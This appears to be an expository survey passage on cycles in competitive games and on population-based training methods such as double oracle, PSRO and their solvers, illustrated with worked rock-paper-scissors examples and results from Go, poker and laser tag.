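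For games with the disc formula, Bertrand and colleagues prove that a set of policies contains a cycle through all its members if the shape they span has the origin inside it, and is transitive if the origin lies outside. They exclude the case where the origin is exactly on the boundary. X and Y span a line that misses the origin, and adding Z makes a triangle that contains it. A hundred policies from the right half of the disc would look like a perfect ranking, but adding a few from the left half could turn that ranking into a cycle.

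This result applies beyond the disc game. Bertrand and colleagues also show that any table of win rates, converted to log-odds, is a sum of disc games, and at most one of these is transitive.

### Spinning tops

Czarnecki and colleagues argue that the games people enjoy limit where cycles occur. Without such a limit, any population could be beaten by a new policy. They picture the policies of such a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the amount of cycling as its width. At the bottom are a few policies that lose to everything. In the middle are many styles of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. Toward the top there are fewer styles, and skill decides the result. The researchers reason that people want a game in which practice helps but different styles can succeed, and that style matters less among the best players.

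"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games such as Go can contain very long cycles of policies, in which each policy beats the next and the last beats the first. In its Go example, two programs each place stones only on their own half of the board. Each half has 180 points, so the order in which a program fills them can encode its identity in about 1,000 bits. Once both programs know whom they are playing, they look up the result on a list agreed in advance, and the one listed as the loser resigns. The list can contain any results, so it can describe a cycle of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies. The same argument gives a cycle of 47 policies for tic-tac-toe, and identities of 36,000 bits for ten minutes of StarCraft.

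These policies lose on purpose, and no sensible player would use one. The proof shows that enormous cycles exist, but not whether they disappear among the strongest policies. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish the spinning-top shape. Their evidence for that shape comes from experiments with nine games: small versions of Go, Hex and Quoridor, two kinds of tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and StarCraft II.

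For the eight board games, they generated about 1,000 policies per game, including some that tried to lose, by running two standard search methods at many depths and with many random seeds. They then grouped each game's policies with a method they call Nash clustering. It finds the equilibrium of the game's table, puts the policies that the equilibrium uses in the first cluster, and repeats this with the remaining policies until none are left. A large cluster means that many styles of about the same strength counter one another. In all nine games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the sequence.

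The sampling may have produced some of this shape. The policies' random seeds matter mainly when the search can't reach the end of the game. On a tiny board, a deep search usually can, so strong policies with different seeds would tend to play alike and the top would look narrow. As the researchers point out, the StarCraft table contains the players from AlphaStar's training, each trained to beat earlier ones, so its shape reflects that training and not necessarily StarCraft.

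Some games don't fit the hypothesis. In Blotto, where players divide a limited number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing as skill increased, because the best players must mix over every ordering of the fields. Kuhn poker, a three-card game invented for study, behaved similarly. Czarnecki and colleagues treat both as games for theorists rather than players. But Kuhn poker is a simplified form of poker, which millions of people play, so the hypothesis is less well supported for games with hidden information.

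### How large a population must be

The spinning top predicts that a population must cover all the styles at its level to be sure of moving up, so the required size shrinks near the top, where there are fewer styles. Suppose a population contains an entire Nash cluster and training then finds a policy that beats every member. That policy must belong to a stronger cluster, because a cluster's equilibrium mixture at least ties with every policy in its own cluster or a weaker one. If the population is too small to cover every style, training can cycle among styles without improving.

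Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on their tables with a deliberately weak learner. It started with the weakest policies and in each round replaced its oldest policy with the weakest one that beat the current population on average. In the real games, small populations cycled, larger ones cycled at a higher level of skill, and almost all populations above a critical size reached the strongest policies. No population size was enough in the disc game, while a game defined by Elo ratings needed only a single policy.

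The prediction is hard to use in advance because finding the width of the middle requires searching the entire game. But it does suggest why it helps for a program to imitate strong human players first. The program then begins higher up, where it needs fewer opponents to keep improving.

### Evidence from human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using samples from more than one billion online chess games. They found that cycles were most common between ratings of 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and that the learner from the earlier experiment reached the top with a population of 50 or more. But their "policies" are bands of Elo ratings, so each one averages over many people with different styles. Where no games existed between two bands, they filled the gap with the Elo formula, which can't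 produce a cycle. These gaps are most likely at the highest and lowest ratings, where there are few players, so the method tends to narrow both ends of the shape.

*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in over 10,000 human games of Chinese chess, with most cycles among players who win between 40 and 60 per cent of the time.

*Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) fits a model to matches between 1,958 professional StarCraft players and estimates that 70 per cent of all groups of three violate "stochastic transitivity", the rule that a player should do worse against a stronger opponent than against a weaker one. A, B and C from the earlier table break this rule, because A wins 90 per cent against B but only 70 per cent against C, the weaker player. A violation therefore need not be a cycle. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs had ever met, so most of the 70 per cent comes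 from the model's predictions, not from matches. The model predicted 76.6 per cent of new StarCraft results correctly, compared with 71.3 per cent for ratings alone. In men's professional tennis, ratings alone did slightly better.

Bertrand and colleagues used results from the same StarCraft website and concluded that the game is mainly transitive, though less so than elite online chess. They asked whether the largest component of the table puts the players in a consistent order, which it can do even if no rating fits the margins between players. The two studies are compatible because professional StarCraft players have a rough ranking, but a player's style still affects how much they win or lose by.

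### A cycle above human level

Human data can't show what happens above human skill, where the spinning top should be narrowest. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this with KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any professional. The researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, using less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. It won by luring KataGo into a blunder, not by playing well. It loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily, so the three form a cycle.

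Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that Go becomes nearly transitive at high skill. The result rules out the strictest version of the spinning top, in which every policy at one level beats every policy below it. Nash clustering allows such upsets, because it requires only that a stronger cluster do at least as well as a weaker one overall. KataGo may also be well below perfect play, which nobody has worked out. For training, however, that distance matters less than the fact that self-play left a simple weakness in a policy stronger than every human.

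If the table contained only KataGo and an amateur, the equilibrium would always play KataGo, and the amateur would look useless. Adding the specially trained opponent, and treating each result as certain, turns the table into rock-paper-scissors, so the equilibrium plays the amateur a third of the time. If a program with KataGo's strength but not its weakness were then added, the equilibrium would play only that program until training found something that beat it.

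## How is the next policy chosen and trained?

The usual way to grow a population is to solve its payoff table and train the next policy against the resulting mixture. The double oracle algorithm calculates both steps exactly, and PSRO adapts it to games too large for that.

### The double oracle algorithm

Double oracle solves two-player zero-sum games whose tables are finite but too large to write out. Each player needs an oracle that finds exact best responses. If the entries are payoffs to the row player, the steps are:

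1. Start with any one row and any one column.
2. Solve the small game made of the rows and columns found so far. The solution is a mixture p of rows and a mixture q of columns.
3. Search the full game for the row r that earns the most against q, and for the column c that holds p to the lowest payoff.
4. Compare the payoff of r against q with the payoff of p against c. If they differ by less than a chosen margin, stop.
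5. Otherwise add r and c to the small game and return to step 2.

Step 4 works because the value of the full game always lies between the two payoffs. Since r is a best response to q, and no column player can hold every row below the value, r earns at least the value against q. By the same reasoning, p earns at most the value against c. If the two payoffs are equal, p and q are an equilibrium of the full game, even though the algorithm may have examined only a few rows and columns.

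The algorithm always finishes because it eventually runs out of rows and columns to add. In the worst case it adds nearly all of them, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes small games in which the number of rounds can grow exponentially. The robot-planning problems of McMahan and colleagues were much easier. In one, the opponent had 32 ways to place a sensor, and the optimal strategy put 99 per cent of its weight on four of them. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 placements, the algorithm took 30 rounds and 18.3 seconds. Solving the whole problem at once took 8,713 seconds, partly because the solver ran short of memory.

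### A game with four strategies

McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020), in *Pipeline PSRO*, use a small game that shows the algorithm at work. It is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth strategy, X, that beats each of the others by 2/5:

| | R | P | S | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −2/5 |
| **P** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2/5 |
| **S** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2/5 |
| **X** | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |

The equilibrium of the full game is for both players to play X. The game is symmetric, so a single population can serve both players. If it starts with only rock, the run goes as follows:

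| Population | Equilibrium of its table | Best response in the full game | Exploitability of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | R | P, which earns 1 | 1 |
| R, P | P | S, which earns 1 | 1 |
| R, P, S | one-third each | X, which earns 2/5 | 2/5 |
| R, P, S, X | X | X, which earns 0 | 0 |

In the second round the population has grown, but its equilibrium is as easy to exploit as before, because always playing paper is no safer than always playing rock. In the third round, rock, paper and scissors each earn 0 against the even mixture, so X is the only strategy that earns more than 0.

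X would also have beaten rock in the first round, but the oracle chose paper because paper wins by more. A best response therefore need not belong to the equilibrium of the full game, and here two of the three additions don't. McAleer and colleagues prove a related result for symmetric zero-sum games. If the population lacks some of the strategies that a full-game equilibrium uses, at least one of the missing strategies doesn't lose to the table's equilibrium. Strategies already in the population earn at most zero against the table's equilibrium, so if every missing strategy lost to it, the full-game equilibrium would lose too. That is impossible, because an equilibrium strategy never loses on average in such a game. An oracle that accepted any strategy that didn't lose could therefore have added X in the first round, though it could also have added paper.

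### Policy-space response oracles

Double oracle needs exact payoffs and exact best responses, and neither is available for a game such as StarCraft. PSRO keeps the loop but estimates both:

1. Give each player one starting policy, usually one that acts at random, and estimate the payoffs by simulation.
2. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before each practice game, draw a policy for every other player from that player's meta-strategy.
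3. Add the new policies to the populations.
4. Simulate the match-ups that are missing from the payoff table.
5. Run a meta-strategy solver on the table to get new meta-strategies, and return to step 2.

Bighashdel and colleagues list three ways PSRO generalizes double oracle. The solver in step 5 can be any rule that turns a payoff table into mixtures, not only one that finds a Nash equilibrium. The oracle in step 2 can be any procedure that finds a good response, such as search or an evolutionary algorithm. The payoffs come from simulation instead of exact calculation. PSRO also allows more than two players and games that aren't zero-sum, although the proof that double oracle reaches an equilibrium of the full game doesn't carry over to every solver.

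Approximate training also makes the stopping rule less reliable. If an exact oracle finds no improvement, none exists, but a training run may have missed one, so researchers often stop after a fixed number of rounds.

### Training against a fixed mixture

Reinforcement learning methods for a single learner assume that the environment follows fixed rules. If the learner takes action a in state s, the probability of reaching state s′ must not change during training. In a game with one opponent, this probability depends on the opponent's action b as well:

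P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

Here T stands for the rules of the game and π for the opponent's policy. If the opponent is also learning, π changes and so does P. If π is fixed, so is P, and the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment, like the dice in a board game. When some information is hidden, as in poker, the learner's history of observations replaces the state.

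A mixture of opponents works the same way. The opponent draws one policy before each game and keeps it until the end, and the learner doesn't see which. The draw is like one more hidden card, dealt with fixed probabilities. Suppose a game lasts ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the opponent is equally likely to always play rock or always play paper. A learner without memory does best by always playing paper, which wins 5 points on average. If the learner has memory, it can play paper first, switch to scissors if that round is a tie, and average 9.5 points.

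Learning is harder because the learner can't see which opponent has been drawn from the mixture. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, point out that the same action in the same situation can lead to different results depending on the opponent drawn, so the learner needs more games to tell good actions from bad ones. Each round of PSRO also typically trains a policy from scratch, even though the new mixture often contains many of the same opponents as the last one.

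### One loop, several older methods

Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods are the same loop with different weights on the opponents. Suppose an opponent's population has K finished policies, listed from oldest to newest, followed by the policy that is still training. Each method is then a vector of K + 1 weights:

| Method | Weights on the opponent's policies |
|---|---|
| Independent learning | (0, 0, …, 0, 1) |
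| Iterated best response | (0, 0, …, 1, 0) |
| Fictitious play | (1/K, 1/K, …, 1/K, 0) |
| Double oracle | Nash equilibrium of the table, then 0 |

In independent learning, each player trains against the other's unfinished policy, so the opponent keeps changing and the argument about fixed mixtures doesn't apply. Iterated best response trains against the newest finished policy, and fictitious play trains against all finished policies equally. None of the three uses the payoff table to choose its weights, so *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wang and Wellman, 2023) describes fictitious play and iterated best response as solvers only in a trivial sense.

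The game with X shows how much the weights matter. Starting from rock, iterated best response adds paper, then scissors, then rock again. It never adds X, because the best response to each of these strategies earns 1 against it, more than X does. Fictitious play adds paper, then paper again, because paper earns 1/2 against an even mixture of rock and paper, while X earns only 2/5. X earns the most against one rock and two papers, so it is the third addition, as in double oracle.

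Fictitious play has never added scissors and doesn't need it. But its even mixture still includes the early mistakes, and once the population contains X, X earns 1.2/t against an even mixture of t policies. Exploitability therefore reaches 0.01 only with 120 policies, nearly all of them copies of X. Solving the payoff table of fictitious play's first four policies would give the equilibrium immediately. So the best mixture for choosing the next opponent need not be the best one to play at the end.

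### Overfitting to one equilibrium

Training against the exact equilibrium of the table has two drawbacks, according to Lanctot and colleagues. With more than two players, or in a game that isn't zero-sum, the table may have several equilibria, and the new policies learn to play only the one that the solver returned. In the concert game, if the solver returns the equilibrium in which both people go to Bach, each player trains with a partner who always goes to Bach, so it learns nothing about meeting at Stravinsky. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium gives no weight to many policies, so the learner never meets them or the situations that only they create.

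Lanctot and colleagues designed projected replicator dynamics to avoid this. It starts from the replicator dynamics that Tuyls and colleagues applied to AlphaGo, in which a policy's share grows when it earns more than the average. For a two-player game in which the players use mixtures x and y and the first player's payoff table is A, the share of policy k changes at the rate

dx_k/dt = x_k [(Ay)_k − xᵀAy].

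The first term in the brackets is policy k's payoff against y, and the second is the whole mixture's payoff. The solver takes many small steps in this direction. Whenever a policy's share falls below γ/(K + 1), where K + 1 is now the number of policies in the population, the solver replaces the mixture with the nearest one that gives every policy at least that share. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, each policy keeps a share of at least 4 per cent.

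In the game with X, consider the second round, when the population contains only rock and paper. Paper beats rock, so rock's share falls until it reaches the minimum. The size of the minimum decides which strategy the oracle adds:

| γ | Mixture of rock and paper | S earns | P earns | X earns | Strategy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | S |
| 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | S |
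| 0.7 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | X |
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | P again |

With γ = 0.7, the loop finds X a round sooner than double oracle. With γ = 1, the solver always returns an even mixture, which makes it fictitious play, and the loop adds a second copy of paper that round. Only values between 0.6 and 0.8 lead directly to X, and in a real game nobody knows the right range beforehand.

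Wang and Wellman address the problem by stopping the calculation early. Their solver, regularized replicator dynamics, starts from an even mixture and runs the replicator dynamics until the players' total regret within the table falls to a chosen threshold. In the example with rock and paper, total regret is twice rock's share, so a threshold of 0.7 stops the calculation when rock's share is about 0.35. The oracle then adds X.

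In Leduc poker, this solver reduced regret much faster than projected replicator dynamics, previously the best solver known for that game. It also beat fictitious play and double oracle in Hex, Connect Four, Go and a version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses. Wang and Wellman found that the solver's approximate equilibria usually had lower regret in the full game than the exact equilibria of the same tables, and they think this explains the improvement. The example is consistent with this explanation, since an opponent can win 1 against always playing paper but only 0.4 against the mixture with 35 per cent rock.

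Keeping a minimum weight on old policies doesn't help when the useful opponent isn't in the population. Smith and colleagues describe such a case in rock-paper-scissors, and the numbers here are chosen to fit their description. Player 1 has policy A, which plays paper 20 per cent of the time and scissors 80 per cent, and policy B, which plays rock 40 per cent and paper 60 per cent. Player 2 has two policies, rock and paper, and plays each half the time in the table's equilibrium.

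Player 1's best response to that mixture is paper. But even with paper added, player 1 can't form the full game's equilibrium, which plays each move a third of the time. Only B ever plays rock, and using B often enough to play rock a third of the time means playing paper at least half the time. Adding rock would have been better, since player 1 could then play each move a third of the time by mixing 5/12 A, 5/12 B and 1/6 rock.

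Smith and colleagues' method chooses rock by training against a different opponent. It averages player 2's networks' estimates of each move's value, and the opponent plays the move with the highest average. Here that move is scissors, so the best response is rock. In Leduc poker and an apple-harvesting game, the method found solutions at least as good as those of ordinary PSRO with much less training.

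### Letting a language model design the solver

Researchers have designed most solvers by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) instead used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and an evolutionary search favors the versions that score best. They used it to write two solvers, one to choose the opponents during training and another to choose the mixture for the final evaluation. They used exact best responses and exact payoffs to test only the solvers.

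The evolved solver was trained on four games and tested on fourteen more, including kinds of poker, Liar's Dice and Blotto. The other solvers in the comparison were an even mixture, Nash equilibrium, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and regret matching, which plays each policy in proportion to how much the player regrets not having used it more. The evolved solver was among the best three in all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability in 12.

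But much of the evolved program was unnecessary. Removing its changing schedule, or the part that mixed in the best single policy, slightly improved its results on the new games. The researchers then wrote a simpler solver that did slightly better still. It uses regret matching, but measures each policy against the plain average of the population instead of the current mixture, and it runs for longer as the table grows. It also uses the same method for training and evaluation, so allowing the two to differ didn't help. The results come from a single run of the search and from games small enough to solve exactly, with fewer than 350,000 decision situations, so they don't show how the solver would perform with neural networks trained on a large game.

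### Laser tag

The 2017 experiments began by measuring the problem that PSRO was meant to solve. In laser tag, two players move around a grid and see only part of it. A player scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the other player back to a starting location. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of policies together by independent learning, repeated the training with different random seeds, and matched policies from different runs. They call this measure joint-policy correlation. If D is the average reward of policies that trained together and O is the average for policies from different runs, the fraction of reward lost is (D − O)/D.

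The population method was a parallel version of PSRO that trains a fixed number of policies at the same time, here ten levels of them. The rewards in the table are the two players' combined points:

| Map | Independent learning: same run | Different runs | Loss | Population method: same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
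| Medium | 23.06 | 9.06 | 63% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8% |
| Large | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15% |

These losses are the ones Lanctot and colleagues report. For the medium map, the losses calculated from their published rewards are instead 61 per cent for independent learning and 13 per cent for the population method, which still does far better. Independent learning lost more on larger maps, where each player saw a smaller part of the map.

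These results show that independently trained policies had adapted to one particular partner. They don't show which policy would win a match, because combined points fall when two policies from different runs tag each other less often. Two other games on similar grids showed almost no such effect, presumably because neither required close coordination. The loss was 0.3 per cent when players collected apples and 2 per cent when both had to reach a destination. In the destination game, where there was little overfitting to correct, the population method's training against a mixture earned less than independent learning, about 90 points instead of 109 with partners from the same run and 91 instead of 106 with partners from different runs.

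Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On the large map, the loss was 24.6 per cent with three levels, 15.6 per cent with five and 15.0 per cent with ten. Playing only the final policy instead of the whole mixture raised the loss to 14.7 per cent on the small map and 27 per cent on the medium one, but lowered it to 11.8 per cent on the large map, so the mixture wasn't always more robust.

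### Leduc poker

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO with neural fictitious self-play on Leduc poker, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Neural fictitious self-play trains two networks for each player. One uses reinforcement learning to learn a best response to the opponent's average behavior, and the other learns to imitate the average of the player's own past best responses.

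Exploitability fell faster at first with PSRO and its parallel version than with neural fictitious self-play, but then it leveled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up lower. The researchers attribute this to PSRO mixing over complete policies before the game starts, whereas neural fictitious self-play learns an average for each decision, including those late in the game. Suppose a good player should bluff a third of the time with a weak hand and call half the time with a middling one. A population with one policy that always does both and another that never does either can't produce both frequencies, because a single weight sets them. Adding a third policy that calls but never bluffs solves the problem, but poker has many more than two such decisions.

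McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XDO*, tested an algorithm that mixes actions at every decision instead of mixing complete policies. It collects the actions that the population's policies choose in each situation, then solves the smaller game restricted to those actions. With exact best responses, PSRO was still more exploitable after 150 rounds than this algorithm was after 7, which supports the explanation that mixing complete policies is inefficient.

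It doesn't fully explain why neural fictitious self-play did better, though. In the same experiment, an exact form of fictitious play performed about as well as PSRO, because averaging at each decision in that way is equivalent to mixing complete policies evenly before the game. Neural fictitious self-play may have benefited from averaging over a best response that changes throughout training, while the 2017 PSRO runs stopped after at most 20 rounds.

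PSRO did, however, win more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents, including a random player and a nearly optimal one. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that its policies learned to recognize weak play during a game and adapt to it because they had trained against a variety of opponents. Exploitability was lowest with γ = 0.4, but γ = 0.1 was best for winning against fixed opponents.

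In Leduc poker, later versions of PSRO still trail counterfactual regret minimization, an older method that works through every decision in the game. The improved version in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) ended with much higher exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports that standard single-policy reinforcement learning methods usually beat neural fictitious self-play, and that PSRO was uncompetitive in most of the games tested.

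## What does an equilibrium of the small table say about the full game?

At an equilibrium of the payoff table, no player gains by switching to another policy in the table. The same strategies may not be an equilibrium of the full game, because the table's entries may be noisy and a policy outside the table may earn more than any policy in it. The 2ε lemma bounds the effect of the noise, and more simulations reduce it, but they don't account for missing policies. To find out how much a missing policy could earn, researchers train one with the oracle.

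### Measuring the gain from missing policies

Suppose the table is exact and a player earns v at its equilibrium. The oracle trains a response that earns v + g against the same opponents, and a true best response would earn at most δ more than that. The player's regret in the full game then has limits on both sides:

1. The trained response exists and earns g more than the equilibrium strategy, so the regret is at least g.
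2. A best response earns at most v + g + δ, so the regret is at most g + δ.

For example, if a trained response wins 0.3 chips per hand more than a poker player's equilibrium strategy, and training stopped within 0.1 chips of a best response, the regret is between 0.3 and 0.4. If both payoffs come from simulation and each is within ε of its true value, the upper limit becomes g + δ + 2ε, where g is the measured gain and δ is the response's maximum distance from a best response. McAleer and colleagues prove a matching result for the end of a run. If the oracle is always within ε₁ of a best response, and the loop stops when no response gains more than ε₂, the small table's equilibrium is an (ε₁ + ε₂)-Nash equilibrium of the full game.

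The bound is hard to apply in a large game because nobody knows δ. In the game with X, suppose the population contains rock, paper and scissors, and training fails to find X. The measured gain is then 0 and the loop stops, although the even mixture's exploitability is 2/5. The bound still holds because δ is 2/5 here, but the researchers would see only the measured gain of 0.

In small games, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating exact best responses. In large ones, approximate best responses give only a lower bound on regret, as Bighashdel and colleagues explain. They report that in 2019 Oliehoek and others named the result of such a search a "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium, meaning that "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". A stronger search may refute it later. KataGo, for example, looked safe until researchers trained an opponent to beat it. A published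 exploitability figure for a large game therefore depends on how hard the researchers tried to exploit the policy, and a policy that is difficult to learn against can look safer than it is.

### When the loop reaches an equilibrium

If payoffs and best responses are exact and each new policy is trained against a Nash equilibrium of the small table, the loop is double oracle and always reaches an equilibrium of a finite game. According to Bighashdel and colleagues, the loop still converges with approximate training, given enough rounds, if the oracle always has some chance of finding a profitable response when one exists.

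In the worst case, the loop has to add every policy first. A player with 3 actions in each of 30 situations has 3³⁰ deterministic policies, or about 206 trillion.

One of the games on which double oracle is slow in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* is a contest to name the bigger number. Each player secretly picks 30 binary digits, one at a time, starting with the most significant. A number wins 2 if it is exactly one bigger than the opponent's and 1 if it is bigger by more, payoffs chosen here to make the algorithm's run easy to follow. The game's state only includes whether the players are level, who is ahead, and whether the lead is exactly one, but each player can choose from 2³⁰ numbers, more than a billion.

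If the population starts with 0, the best response is 1, because it wins 2 and every larger number wins only 1. In the table of 0 and 1, the equilibrium is to play 1, and the best response to that is 2. The loop keeps adding one number at a time. The equilibrium of the full game is to name the highest number, but the loop takes more than a billion rounds to reach it, and the exploitability of the table's equilibrium stays at 2 until the last round.

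The payoff of 2 matters because it makes each best response unique. If every bigger number won exactly 1, all the bigger numbers would be equally good responses, and the number of rounds would depend on how the oracle broke the tie. Always choosing the smallest would again take a billion rounds, while choosing at random would take about 21 on average. For games written out as trees, the paper's bounds assume that ties break in the worst possible way, but for games given by step-by-step rules with hidden information, the bounds hold however ties break.

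The paper also uses a guess-the-string game, in which one player hides a string of digits and the other tries to guess it. With n binary digits, the hider must use all 2ⁿ strings equally often, because the guesser could exploit any string used more often than the rest. An exact equilibrium therefore needs exponentially many policies, whatever order the loop adds them in. An approximate equilibrium needs far fewer. For example, a hider who chooses evenly among 100 strings loses at most one game in a hundred. But in the bigger-number game, stopping early leaves a large error.

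Changing the solver wouldn't remove the worst case. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers any solver that uses only the payoffs in the table, including Nash equilibrium, α-Rank, projected replicator dynamics and an even mixture. For each such solver and each starting policy, the paper constructs a game of any chosen size on which the loop either never reaches an equilibrium or adds every strategy before reaching one, even though the game's equilibrium can use as few as one strategy.

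Some other solver can solve the same games quickly. Zhang and colleagues prove that if a game's equilibrium uses S strategies, a solver designed for that game finishes within S + 2 rounds. Designing it requires the payoffs of the full game, so it isn't usable in practice. The result shows that slow progress comes from a bad match between solver and game, and that we can't detect the mismatch from the table alone. The result is little evidence of how common such games are. The robot-planning problems of McMahan and colleagues, for instance, took only dozens of rounds.

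### Why adding a policy can make the result worse

Researchers usually stop PSRO long before it converges, so the quality of the unfinished result matters. That quality can fall from one round to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* gives an example with three strategies, here called A, B and C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| **C** | 0 | 2 | 0 |

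If the population contains only A, the most an opponent can win is 1, by playing B. Once B joins the population, the table's equilibrium is to play B all the time, and an opponent can win 2 by playing C. Exploitability doubles because the table contains a policy that beats A but none that beats B. The paper sums both players' exploitability, so its figures for the two rounds are 2 and 4. In a version with nine strategies, exploitability rises in every round except the last.

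The population itself hasn't become worse. A player who mixes two-thirds A and one-third B loses at most 2/3, which is less than A alone would lose. The table's equilibrium misses this mixture because it is computed without C.

The same happens in the game with X. With rock and paper in the population, the table's equilibrium is always to play paper, and scissors earns 1 against it. If the player instead chooses rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds, scissors earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, paper earns 1/3 and X earns 2/5, so the exploitability is 2/5. No mixture of rock and paper is less exploitable, because X earns 2/5 against all of them.

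| Population | Exploitability of the table's equilibrium | Exploitability of the least exploitable mixture |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1 | 1 |
| R, P | 1 | 2/5 |
| R, P, S | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| R, P, S, X | 0 | 0 |

The figures in the last column can never rise as the population grows, because every mixture available in one round is still available in the next. Jordan and others introduced the mixture behind these figures in 2010 as the minimum-regret constrained profile. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls its exploitability "population exploitability" and proves that it reaches zero exactly when the players' policy hulls contain an equilibrium of the full game.

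### Training against the least exploitable mixture

Anytime double oracle makes this mixture the target of training. Each player may use only its own population, while the opponent may use any strategy in the full game. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. For each player, find the mixture of the population that loses the least to any opponent.
2. For each player, find a best response to the other player's mixture and add it to the population. If several are equally good, choose one that the population doesn't already contain.
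3. Stop when neither player has a new best response.

With rock and paper in the table, step 1 can return one-third rock and two-thirds paper. The best response to this mixture is X, so the algorithm stops without adding scissors.

Without the requirement to choose a new response, the algorithm could stall at an exploitability of 2/5. A mixture of two-fifths rock and three-fifths paper is equally hard to exploit, and both paper and X earn 2/5 against it. If the oracle returned paper, the population and the next mixture would stay the same. The article warns that reinforcement learning may have difficulty finding new best responses and suggests rewarding the learner for being different.

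Large games have too many opponents to list for step 1, so Anytime PSRO trains a single opponent throughout the round. This opponent keeps learning to beat the mixture while a simple rule moves the mixture's weight toward the policies that do best against it. An exact version computes a new best response for each adjustment of the mixture, or for each batch of adjustments, and the mixture's exploitability can rise only by the size of the approximation errors. The large-scale version loses this guarantee because its opponent is always only partly trained.

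The experiments support the idea, though the benefit varies by game. On random games with 500 strategies, anytime double oracle had far lower exploitability than double oracle. In Leduc poker with exact best responses, it was less exploitable for most of the run, but the two methods finished about level. With neural networks, anytime PSRO was only competitive with PSRO in Leduc poker, though it improved more steadily, and it did better in Goofspiel, a bidding game with 13 cards. The difference was clearest in a game where players choose points on a continuous landscape. PSRO needed about five million practice games to become less exploitable than its random starting policy, while anytime PSRO rarely got worse and was less exploitable than PSRO throughout.

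*Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds an ordinary best response in each round, along with the average, over the whole round, of a strategy that keeps changing as it trains. The averaged policy can itself be a mixture, so it can replace several deterministic policies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, one policy that plays each move a third of the time replaces three that each play a single move.

However, the least exploitable mixture isn't always the best one to train against. Wang and Wellman found that adding a policy to the population may hardly change this mixture. The next round then trains against nearly the same opponent and produces a similar policy.

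Global PSRO, a method from Zhang and colleagues, trains responses to several mixtures, estimates how exploitable the population would be with each response added, and keeps the response that gives the lowest estimate. It also keeps the opponent it trained to make that estimate. In the game with X, suppose the population contains rock and paper. Training against paper alone produces scissors, which would leave the population's exploitability at 2/5. Training against one-third rock and two-thirds paper produces X, which would reduce it to 0, so the method adds X. Across several benchmark games, Global PSRO reached lower exploitability than earlier versions of PSRO given the same amount of play, and it needed fewer policies.

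### Comparing ways of growing a population

Each solver produces a different population, so comparing solvers means comparing sets of policies. Many papers instead compare one mixture from each set, computed by the solver that guided the training. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, show that this can be misleading. They found the practice in the 2017 PSRO paper, in widely used public code and in a paper from their own group.

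Their example is a symmetric game with three strategies, here called U, V and W. V beats U by 0.1, W beats U by 3, and V beats W by 2, so the equilibrium is to play V. Double oracle and fictitious play both start with U and add W. Double oracle then adds V, while fictitious play adds W again and finds V a round later. The table gives the exploitability after each round:

| Round | Double oracle: table's equilibrium | Fictitious play: even mixture | Double oracle: least exploitable mixture | Fictitious play: least exploitable mixture |
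|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.37 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.03 | 0 | 0 |

In the second round, the usual comparison puts fictitious play ahead by 1.5 to 2, although the two populations are identical. In the third round, fictitious play seems to improve again, although its population has gained nothing new. In the fourth, its population contains every strategy it needs but still looks bad, because the even mixture includes the early mistakes. Comparing populations by their least exploitable mixtures gives the correct result in all three rounds.

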